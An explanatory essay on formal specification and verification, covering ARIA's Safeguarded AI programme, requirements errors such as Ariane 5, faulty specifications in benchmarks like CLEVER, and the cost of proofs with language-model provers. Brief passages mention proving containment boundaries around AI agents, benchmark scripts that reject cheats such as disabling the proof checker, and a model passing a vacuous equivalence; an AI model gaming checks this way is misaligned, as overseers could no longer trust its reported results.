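The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under Dalrymple. According to Ammann, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

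ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, which was meant to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. Dalrymple wrote in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then cancelled the second round of physical applications, for which it had planned £8.4 million (ARIA, 2024). The agency says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, but was proved wrong. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

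| Part of the programme | Original plan | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for world models, specifications and certificates | Languages, software and interfaces | Continues with a wider scope, plus the £18m from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18m | Cancelled |
| Physical applications, such as energy networks | £5.4m, then £8.4m | First round runs to its planned end, second cancelled |
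| Cybersecurity | Not a separate part | £22m for eight projects |

ARIA originally wanted proofs about what an AI does in the physical world, but much of the new work uses AI to prove that other software is secure. The eight projects also include some work on containing AI agents. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to physical systems before the programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA doesn't expect proofs to be enough even for software. Its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use. The call therefore sets out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent "red team" then spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the builders study the attacks and choose the next target. ARIA uses this testing to validate the specifications,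 while the proofs check the code.

The call scheduled the first of these projects to start in September 2026, so it is too early for results. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites the zlib proof as evidence that AI can already help with real software, but that proof needs no model of the physical world. *Containment Verification* (2026) comes closer to guaranteed safe AI. It uses Dafny to prove that a boundary around an AI agent enforces its policy whatever the model tries to do, provided that every real effect passes through that boundary.

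The physical applications are at an earlier stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for these uses, but ARIA's programme page doesn't yet list one with a safety certificate.

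## Where requirements errors come from and what they cost

If the people ARIA's pharmaceutical team interviewed forgot to mention something, the team's models probably lack it too, and a proof about the models can't reveal the gap. *Requirements* are what people want a system to do, usually stated in ordinary language. A requirements error is a mistake in the requirements or in how developers understand them, so it arises before anyone writes a formula. If such errors cause most serious failures, neither better provers nor a perfect translation from English into logic will prevent those failures.

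### Errors on two spacecraft

The most detailed evidence comes from NASA. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She focused on those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each one, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely.

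About half of these errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were in functions that the software had but performed incorrectly. Others were missing operations, often checks that incoming data were reasonable. The rest were wrong values in conditions or limits and faulty interactions with other parts of the system.

Most of the faults inside a component came from developers misunderstanding the requirements or not having them. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type. Faulty interactions between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and much less from misunderstandings within a team. The developers often had no documentation of how the hardware behaved.

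Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to begin with inadequate requirements, while other errors more often begin in design. Requirements errors probably make up a larger share of her sample than of all errors, because the sample includes only errors still present at integration. Programmers had presumably caught many coding mistakes by testing each part separately, but a test based on an incomplete requirement doesn't check what the requirement leaves out. The comparison between safety-related and other errors is more reliable, since the same earlier tests had missed both.

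Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after the system is in use. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they examine seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed after launch because of unexpected events in flight. A team that had formalised every requirement it knew about before launch would still have had to revise its specification.

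### Control systems and company surveys

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, found a similar pattern in industrial control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses incidents that the agency had first published in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade-press summary, gives the primary causes of 34 incidents as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

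| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system was in service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specification caused three times as many incidents as design and implementation, the category that includes programming mistakes. But there were only 34 incidents, so even if HSE had drawn them at random, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. HSE also chose case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, which may have favoured incidents with a simple explanation. These were failures of whole control systems, so some may have had little to do with software.

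Surveys of companies cover more ordinary software. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) reports on NaPiRE, a survey of practitioners at 228 companies in 10 countries about their problems with requirements. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) gives figures from 74 organisations in Brazil. Of these, 31 (42%) named incomplete or hidden requirements among their most critical problems, and 31 named requirements that were too abstract. Respondents also often cited poor communication.

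These answers show that the sceptics' worry about incomplete requirements is common in industry. The survey asked only about problems with requirements, so we can't use it to tell whether requirements cause more trouble than programming. Respondents may also blame requirements for a delay that had several causes.

### Ariane 5 and the assumption that failed

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket left its flight path and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The rocket had two inertial reference systems, computers that use motion sensors to work out the rocket's position and orientation. Both systems failed at the same time, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry.

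The software came from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Easterbrook (2005), in lecture slides on the accident, traces this continued running to an Ariane 4 requirement, included in case the countdown stopped between nine and five seconds before launch. Ariane 5 had no such requirement, so the function did not need to run after lift-off.

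The function calculated a number called BH, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software then converted BH to a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so BH exceeded that limit. The conversion failed about 30 seconds after lift-off, roughly ten seconds before the function was due to stop.

The programmers had protected other conversions in the same part of the code against this error. They left this one unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because an analysis for Ariane 4 had shown that BH could not physically become so large. That analysis was correct. In logical form, the assumption and its fate look like this:

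```
in the first 40 seconds of every Ariane 4 flight:
    −32768 ≤ BH ≤ 32767        true

in the first 40 seconds of every Ariane 5 flight:
    −32768 ≤ BH ≤ 32767        false
```

The formula stayed the same when the rocket changed. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the engineers' argument was sound relative to their world model, but that model described the wrong rocket.

The error led to disaster because the designers also assumed that any fault in an inertial reference system would be a random hardware fault. They therefore designed the faulty computer to shut down and let the other take over. That works when one computer breaks, but both computers ran the same software on nearly the same measurements, so both shut down. The power grid's backup controller would be just as useless if it relied on the same false assumption as the main one.

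This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39* reprints the Board's finding that "specification and design errors" in this software caused the failure. The Board added that adequate tests of the inertial reference system or of the complete flight control system could have exposed the problem. According to Easterbrook, the requirements for the inertial reference system contained no Ariane 5 trajectory data, so tests based on them could not include the rocket's higher velocity, and engineers considered a full integration test too difficult or expensive.

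### What formalising can reveal

One of Lutz's six recommendations was to use formal specifications alongside requirements in natural language. A small example shows how this helps. Suppose a shop's manager writes: "Domestic orders over 50 euros ship free. Light parcels cost 5 euros and heavy ones 9." The person formalising this has to ask what "light" means, because a solver needs a number. With the answer, the rules for domestic orders become:

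```
total > 50     →  price = 0
weight ≤ 2     →  price = 5
weight > 2     →  price = 9
```

A solver can now check whether every order has exactly one shipping price. The check fails for a 1 kg order worth 60 euros, which would have to ship for both 0 and 5 euros, so no program can meet this specification. The manager meant free shipping to take priority, and adding "total ≤ 50" to the last two lines fixes the conflict. If someone had forgotten the line for heavy parcels, the same check would have found orders with no fixed shipping price.

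But the solver accepts the rules even if the manager should have written "50 euros or more". The formula matches what the manager wrote, so an order of exactly 50 euros still gets the wrong price. The solver also cannot detect that delivery to an island costs extra, because the formula has no variable for islands. The check covers every combination of total and weight, which may give the false impression that it covers every case the shop will meet.

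These limits differ for the main kinds of requirements error:

| Kind of error | Example | Formalising can reveal | Formalising can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | nobody decides what a cash machine does if the line fails during a withdrawal | gaps among the events and variables in the formula | an event or variable that nobody included |
| Misunderstood interface | one team sends weights in pounds and another reads them as kilograms | a conflict, if both teams write down their units | a difference in something neither team writes down |
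| Wrong assumption about the environment | a rocket's horizontal velocity stays low | that a proof depends on the assumption | that the assumption is false |

Ariane 5 belongs in the last row. To prove that the conversion never fails, someone would have had to write down a limit on BH and justify it, and an engineer moving the software to a new rocket could then have questioned that assumption. A check would have failed immediately if the requirements had included Ariane 5's trajectory. Otherwise, a verifier could only have confirmed the Ariane 4 result.

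So the benefit of a formula depends on the practices that accompany it. Lutz also recommended identifying hazards early, encouraging informal conversation between teams, and telling developers and testers when requirements change. These practices can supply facts that the specification's author lacks. She also wanted requirements for defensive design, such as input checks and sensible behaviour in unexpected conditions. A limit on BH, with a safe response to values above it, would have protected Ariane 5 even if nobody had realised that the new trajectory mattered.

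Formalising can also introduce mistakes, such as the "weight < 2" slip in the earlier shipping example. But the person who writes the formula has to ask questions that a reader of the English text can skip, and some of the answers expose errors before any proof begins.

### Whether late repairs cost much more

The usual financial argument for this effort is that requirements errors cost little to fix early and far more to fix late. A wrong sentence in a requirements document takes a minute to correct at first, but after a year of development it may affect hundreds of lines of code, many tests and the user manual. Jackson and Wing base their case for lightweight methods partly on this argument.

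The best-known figures on the cost of late repairs come from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the book's cost curve to large projects of the 1970s at IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defence contractor TRW. On the larger projects, the cost of a repair rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili put the rising cost of late repairs first in their list of ten findings about software defects.

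Boehm never claimed that every project behaves this way. Data he published in 1980 gave a much flatter curve for small projects. He also discussed a million-line missile defence system on which design changes took only about twice the effort of later changes to code and tests. He attributed this to the team's early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture.

Other writers often repeated the large figures without new evidence. Menzies and colleagues found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related works. They identified nine sources with data from real projects, but could not get the underlying data for most of the claims. A 2004 NASA report presented nine sets of figures as study results, but only Boehm's set rested on real project data of the kind the report claimed. Four of the others were invented examples, and another came from a pen-and-paper exercise.

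Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each defect arose and when somebody removed it. These are the times for errors that arose in the requirements:

| Stage at which the team removed the error | Median time (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
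| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The data show nothing close to a fiftyfold increase. For these errors, the difference between the stages was not statistically significant. It was significant for errors that arose in planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to remove in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

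A twofold or threefold rise could still be real, because the repair times varied so much that the test might easily miss it. For requirements errors removed in system testing, the middle half of the times spanned 108 minutes. Menzies and colleagues calculated these times by dividing all the time a team spent on a task, such as a test session, by the number of defects it removed. This counts the fixed time needed for testing as repair time, which should make late repairs look slower and so favour Boehm's claim. But it also hides the rare errors that take much longer to fix. If one error takes ten hours and 19 others take five minutes each, every error counts as about 35 minutes.

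The projects were also very unlike Boehm's. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the median team had six people. All used the Team Software Process, which emphasises early review and was developed by the employer of two of the paper's authors. The data stop before delivery and don't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. They are good evidence against a universal law, as Menzies and colleagues intended, but weak evidence about large safety-critical systems. At a series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios for such systems of 137 and 117 between repairs after delivery and early repairs, again without publishing the data.

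Whether formal specifications save money depends heavily on the ratio. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a specification, and each error it exposes takes 13 minutes to fix immediately. If the same error would take 50 times as long to fix in testing, each discovery saves more than ten hours, and the team recovers its 100 hours after ten errors. If the later fix would instead take 24 minutes, the median from the 171 projects, each discovery saves 11 minutes, and the team would have to find about 545 errors to recover the same time.

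This calculation leaves out the harm an error does before anyone repairs it. Protecting the conversion on Ariane 5 would probably have been a small change at any point before launch, but nobody made it, and the rocket was lost. When a failure is that expensive, a specification can be worth its cost if it exposes a single such error, even one that would have been cheap to repair. A small online shop that can refund a wrong shipping charge has much less reason to write a specification.

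## How often expert-written formal specifications are wrong

All these sums assume that the specification is right. Experts have published wrong specifications for about as long as they have published proofs about programs. The best-known case began in 1969, when the computer scientist Peter Naur printed a short program with a proof of its correctness. The program takes a text with blanks or line breaks between the words, and lays it out under three rules:

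1. A line may end only where the input has a blank or a line break.
2. Each line holds as much as possible.
3. No line is longer than a fixed maximum.

When Goodenough and Gerhart published *Toward a theory of test data selection* in 1975, many people believed that only proof, not testing, could establish that a program was correct. The paper defended testing, partly by looking for errors in programs already proved correct. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of a later article with the same name, reports that Goodenough and Gerhart found seven errors in Naur's program, some minor and some serious.

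They blamed the trouble partly on the specification, which does have gaps. If lines hold at most 10 characters and the text contains a 12-letter word, no output can satisfy all three rules. The rules don't specify whether to keep two consecutive blanks. They also don't require the output to contain the input's words, so an empty page satisfies them, just as an empty list satisfies a requirement that the output be in order.

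Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a longer and much more careful specification, also in English. Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, thought it about as careful as such a text can be, but still found six of his "seven sins" of specification in it. For example, it requires the output to match the input up to the point of an error, but doesn't define that point. Suppose lines hold 10 characters, a longer word counts as an error, and the text begins "an incomprehensible rule". The program could stop after "an", or print "incomprehe" on the next line before stopping.

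Some of Meyer's complaints are debatable. For example, he saw a contradiction in a text that calls the input a sequence of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another. A reader of the blog summary replied that the input is a sequence of characters, which can be viewed as a sequence of words.

Naur's specification and its replacement were both in English, so the case is better evidence about proofs than about formal specifications. Meyer used the case to argue for more formality. He restated the problem in terms of sets and relations, then applied what he had learned to write a better English description.

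Published examples other than Naur's were faulty too. Gerhart and Yelowitz (1976), in *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies*, listed errors, inconsistencies and confusing points in a variety of published algorithms. Authors were using many of these to teach formal specification and correctness proofs, so they had presumably chosen them with care. We can't calculate an error rate from the list, because it leaves out the sound examples. Proof assistants can now prevent many of the mistakes people make in handwritten proofs, but not mistakes in the specification.

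### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three coordinate several computers over a network. Code review and testing turned up 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

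| Location of the fault | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network, disk or clients | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no errors in the verified protocols. Most of the bugs arose where verified code met unverified code, because the proofs relied on assumptions that the unverified code or its surroundings didn't satisfy. Ariane 5 had the same kind of failure. The three specification bugs matter more than their number suggests, because a team can test or verify the connecting code later, but a finished proof doesn't show whether its specification is wrong.

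Testers found a similar pattern in CompCert, the verified C compiler. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers they tested.

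In CompCert, the cases of silently wrong code came from the front end, which had no proof at the time. Another fault was in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor cannot encode. The assembler rejected them, so this fault did little harm. Csmith found no wrong code in the verified part after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler had bugs in the corresponding part.

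Both studies examined finished systems, whose developers had already corrected many specifications during proof attempts. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, cite industry reports that specification defects make up a substantial share of the problems found during such attempts. They add that the seL4 kernel team had to revise its specifications extensively. The three specification bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study are therefore the ones that remained after these corrections, and their number doesn't show how often a first draft is wrong.

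### An audit of 161 specifications

The best evidence on specifications that have been through less of this comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. For each task, people wrote a formal reference specification by hand. A language model reads an English description of the task, writes its own specification, and has to prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

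In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used this procedure to check the reference specifications. They gave all 161 tasks to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. If an agent couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent because they differed, it had to explain why, with an argument or a counterexample. It could say that one specification was wrong because it contradicted the description or the test cases, or that both were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

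Sosso and colleagues compiled their list from Claude's results, which they inspected themselves. The list contains 80 faulty references, almost exactly half of those in the benchmark. In another 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the description allowed other readings. The researchers sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted all of them and are correcting the benchmark.

The authors' agreement matters because an AI agent that has failed to prove something may be too quick to blame the task. The other two agents are a further check, since their results didn't affect the list. Between them, they blamed the reference in 77 of the 81 tasks where the reference or a definition it relied on was faulty. They also blamed 8 of the 80 references that the list treats as sound. All eight of those complaints came from GPT-5.4, and five were about ambiguous descriptions.

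The faults fall into these groups, with five references counted twice because they had two faults each:

| Fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes a different task | 21 | it asks for the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| "P and Q" in place of "if P, then Q" | 15 | no result is correct for a modulus of 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | the area of a triangle can be any number |
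| Missing condition or special case | 12 | zero counts as a positive even number |
| Lean's arithmetic, types or default values behave unexpectedly | 11 | a negative score becomes 0 |
| A "for all" that includes impossible cases | 7 | a rule about digits can't hold for the number 0 |
| A condition that is trivially true | 5 | "or" in place of "and" cancels the main requirement |
| Too strict | 2 | the error margin is too small for a rounded answer |

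Of the 80 references, 48 contain at least one mistake in the use of Lean. More of these errors therefore came from translating into logic than from misunderstanding the task, which supports the sceptics' complaint about notation. This result is also encouraging, because many such mistakes follow a recognisable pattern that software can look for.

### How missing parentheses remove a condition

One of the 12 references with missing parentheses concerns the area of a triangle with base a and height h. A simplified version of the fault looks like this:

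```
a = 0 → area = 0  and  (a ≠ 0 → 2·area = a·h)
```

The author presumably wanted two rules, one for a base of zero and one for every other base:

```
(a = 0 → area = 0)  and  (a ≠ 0 → 2·area = a·h)
```

But in Lean "and" binds more tightly than the arrow, much as multiplication binds more tightly than addition. Lean therefore reads the first formula as:

```
a = 0 → (area = 0  and  (a ≠ 0 → 2·area = a·h))
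```

Take a = 4 and h = 3, so the correct area is 6. The formula begins with "if a = 0", which is false here, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The specification therefore accepts 6, but also 17 and −1,000. It could restrict the area only for triangles with a base of zero, and the inner rule about a ≠ 0 never applies to those. A program that always returns 0 meets the specification, and the proof is very short. Checking whether the formula rejects an area of 17 would have revealed the error.

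The 15 references with "and" in place of "if" usually have the opposite fault. Consider a program that returns the remainder of 2ⁿ after division by p. Its author knows that p must be positive, and writes:

```
p > 0  and  result = 2ⁿ mod p
```

This makes "p > 0" part of the postcondition, although it should be the precondition. When p is 0, the formula is false whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification if it has to hold for every p. If an implication arrow replaced "and", any return value would satisfy the formula when p is 0.

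An impossible specification can even pass CLEVER's own test. The test asks for a proof that, for every program f:

f meets the model's specification for all inputs, if and only if f meets the reference for all inputs.

If no program meets either specification, the two are equivalent, because both are false for every program. Claude twice proved an equivalence of this kind, and the benchmark accepted both proofs.

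For two tasks, nobody knows whether any program can meet the specification. One is to return the n-th prime among the Fibonacci numbers for every n, but mathematicians don't know whether there are infinitely many such primes. The other depends in the same way on the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about a simple process on whole numbers.

### Why half is probably too high for deployed systems

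Some faults in CLEVER matter much more than others. A specification that requires the smallest prime instead of the largest is useless, whereas one that fails only when p is 0 might cause no trouble for years. Also, no running system had relied on these specifications. CLEVER supplied example programs for only 43 of its tasks and complete correctness proofs for only 4. A team building a verified system would discover that a specification was impossible to satisfy as soon as it tried to finish the proof.

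Proving a program correct might not reveal that its specification is too weak. In the audit, Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the 81 faulty reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues identified 17 of the 81 as having faults of types that tend to weaken a specification, and Claude completed the proof for 13 of these, compared with only 21 of the other 64. The split is rough because they inferred each fault's effect from its type instead of judging each case, but it is what we would expect if proof mostly filters out specifications that are too strong. The specifications of deployed systems may therefore contain far fewer faults than CLEVER's, but a larger share of those faults may make the specification too weak.

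CLEVER may also be worse than other benchmarks. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues used several automatic provers to try to prove that existing programs met existing specifications. This exposed faults in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries (35%), but only 6 of 189 entries (3%) from VERINA, a similar benchmark. Some of these faults were in the programs rather than the specifications. Proof attempts also miss many weak specifications, so 3% is probably too low for VERINA, but both figures came from the same method.

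The number of errors found depends heavily on how thoroughly people check. Another group tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs and outputs and flagged 18 of the 161, less than a quarter as many as the audit found. Bursuc and colleagues' small sample of weak specifications in the vericoding benchmark may be an undercount for the same reason.

### Defects in mathematical benchmarks

Mathematical theorems stated in Lean can also differ from the textbook problems behind them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five collections of mathematical problems, about 10,300 statements in total.

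Many of their checks concern arithmetic. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if the numbers are natural numbers. The formula (n − 5) + 5 = n is therefore false for n = 3, where the left side is 5. The checker looks for such operations, tries to prove that the problematic case can't occur, and issues a warning if it fails.

The checks produced 4,833 findings, but this is not a count of errors, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems and many warnings are false alarms. On one benchmark, a language model that reviewed the warnings dismissed about a third of them. Only 398 findings came with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem. Half of those were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom lets a prover assume a statement without proving it, which makes cheating possible but doesn't mean the statement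 is a bad translation.

In FormalMath, the largest collection, the checks proved 141 faults in 5,560 statements, or about one in 40. The real number is probably higher, because pattern matching can't detect a condition that an author forgot. These figures are also weaker evidence about experts than CLEVER's, because language models drafted the statements in most such benchmarks.

A small mistake made a CombiBench theorem about repeating sequences vacuous. Its author wanted N to be the smallest period of a sequence, and so assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and every sequence repeats itself after 0 steps, so no sequence satisfied the assumption.

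Sometimes the English problem statement was already wrong. A problem in ProverBench gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this means x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The source had swapped x and u. With x = 1 and u = 2, y is 4 and both sides equal 16.

Reviewers can also be wrong when they judge a formal statement faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a theorem about linear maps for omitting the textbook's condition that the space be finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The theorem is true without the condition if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does, so the formal version is more general than the textbook exercise. Such mistakes are another reason to value the CLEVER team's review of every finding in the audit of its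 benchmark.

Faulty statements can lower or raise the scores of AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults and gave two provers both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Correcting a statement that is too weak makes the problem harder, and pass rates fell on a corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet.

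Formal statements that are too weak can also lead to false reports of discoveries. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

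## What proofs cost, and how far language models have cut the cost

Mathematicians can run Aristotle on an open problem and do none of the proof themselves. The people who verified the first large programs wrote most of their proofs by hand, which took years. The best-documented case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that has since flown on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Its developers proved that the C code behaves only as an abstract specification allows. Klein (2009), reporting for the team, gives the sizes and the labour:

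| Part | Lines | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 | 2 person-years |
| Detailed specification, translated from the prototype | 13,000 | 3 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Proof | 165,000 | 11 person-years |

The team spent another nine person-years on proof tools and libraries, which is why many papers list seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team objects in a 2025 blog post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, that these totals include reusable libraries and software-generated proofs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of C, including the code that starts the machine.

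For seL4, the proof took 33 times as long as writing the abstract specification, well above the tenfold ratio that Jackson and Wing estimated. But this ratio understates the work of specifying, because some of it happened during the proof. In the first stage of the proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the design or its algorithms.

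CompCert, the verified C compiler, was a project of similar size. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes using the proof assistant Coq both to write the compiler and to prove it correct. By rough estimates, the project took six person-years and produced 100,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of compiler.

In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) estimate that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded software, but less than full certification for high-assurance use. A helicopter manufacturer might pay that much, but an online shop would not.

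### Where the labour went

A proof can't follow a loop through every possible number of rounds, so somebody has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every round. The square-root program shown earlier keeps two bounds, `low` and `high`, and halves the gap between them. A suitable invariant is:

low² ≤ n < high².

At the start, `low` is 0 and `high` is n + 1, so the invariant holds. Each round picks a number `mid` between the bounds. If `mid`² ≤ n, the program sets `low` to `mid`, and otherwise it sets `high` to `mid`. Either way, the invariant still holds. When the loop stops, `high` = `low` + 1, and the invariant becomes `low`² ≤ n < (`low` + 1)², which is the postcondition. Each step is easy to check, but someone had to think of the invariant, because neither the specification nor the program states it.

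The invariants of seL4 describe the whole kernel. One of them is that a program must be waiting for a reply whenever permission to reply to it exists. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and every kernel operation has to preserve all of them. With 50 operations, 150 invariants would give 7,500 combinations to check, and doubling both would quadruple that to 30,000. Many of the checks are trivial, but invariants still took 80% of the eight person-years spent on the first stage of the proof.

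Proofs also need *lemmas*, smaller theorems that lead to the main one. When seL4 deletes an object, it makes one quick check instead of searching all of memory for references to the object. Proving this check sufficient took a chain of lemmas. Roughly, every object in use has a permission that points to it, and each such permission descends from the permission for the surrounding memory. So if the permission for that memory has no descendants, nothing in it is in use.

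Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large projects. They found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement, measured by the number of different definitions in it. A statement twice as large would therefore need about four times as much proof.

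Klein and colleagues reported that the rule held within each project, but that the constants differed widely between projects. In most cases the relationship was also much weaker until they ignored definitions that the proof never used. A later study of about 200 articles in an archive of proofs found a good fit for only about 50, although proofs about software were especially common among those. Klein and colleagues also found that labour grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together the results suggest that doubling a specification quadruples the labour, but nobody had yet shown that the size of individual lemmas tracks the size of a whole specification.

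If the rule does apply to whole systems, dividing them into independent parts should help a great deal. Suppose verifying a specification of size S costs c·S². Splitting it into k equal modules would reduce the cost to:

k · c · (S/k)² = c·S²/k.

Heiser argues that proving ten modules separately would take a tenth of the effort, not counting the work of proving that they fit together. He calls this argument vastly oversimplified, and doubts that modularity would help with seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else.

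Each change to the program can break invariants that people have already proved. Klein reports what three changes to seL4 cost:

| Change | Size or building time | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| New call that combines several existing ones | one day | less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Permissions that a program can use once to reply | less than 5% of the code | about one person-year |

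The third change was small, but it made the kernel create and delete permissions in places where the old invariants had ruled this out. Repairing the proof took 17% as much effort as the original proof. Local optimisations take little effort to verify again, and a verified kernel shouldn't need the bug fixes that take up much of ordinary maintenance.

### What solvers and language models took over

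Automatic verifiers such as Dafny reduced this labour before language models did. The programmer still writes the invariants, but a logic solver fills in most of the steps between them. Heiser compares a few operating-system projects and finds that the automatic tools might need about a fifth as much proof for a specification of the same size, though he doesn't claim a trend from so few systems. He warns against comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code, which many papers do. For the same sorting program, proving that the output is a rearrangement of the input takes more work than proving only that it is in order.

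Language models can supply the invariants too. In each of DafnyBench's 782 verification tasks, the model receives a finished program with its specification and has to add whatever Dafny needs to complete the proof. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the tasks. By September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues had measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 and about 96% for at least one other model.

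Their own vericoding benchmark is harder, because the model has to write the program as well. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition requires every digit to be 0 or 1, and the postcondition requires the result to be a list of such digits whose value is the sum of the two input values. Carrying digits from one column to the next is simple to program, but the proof needs an invariant that relates the carry to the columns already added.

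The model fills the gaps in a prepared file with a program and a proof. A script rejects known ways of cheating, such as switching off the proof checker, and then the verifier runs. If it reports errors, the model receives them and tries again, up to five times in all, or ten for the hardest group of tasks. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, discarded some that failed quality checks, and reported these main results:

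| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

A team that used one model would have got the results in the second-to-last column, although people usually quote the last one. The Lean row excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, on which the success rate was higher.

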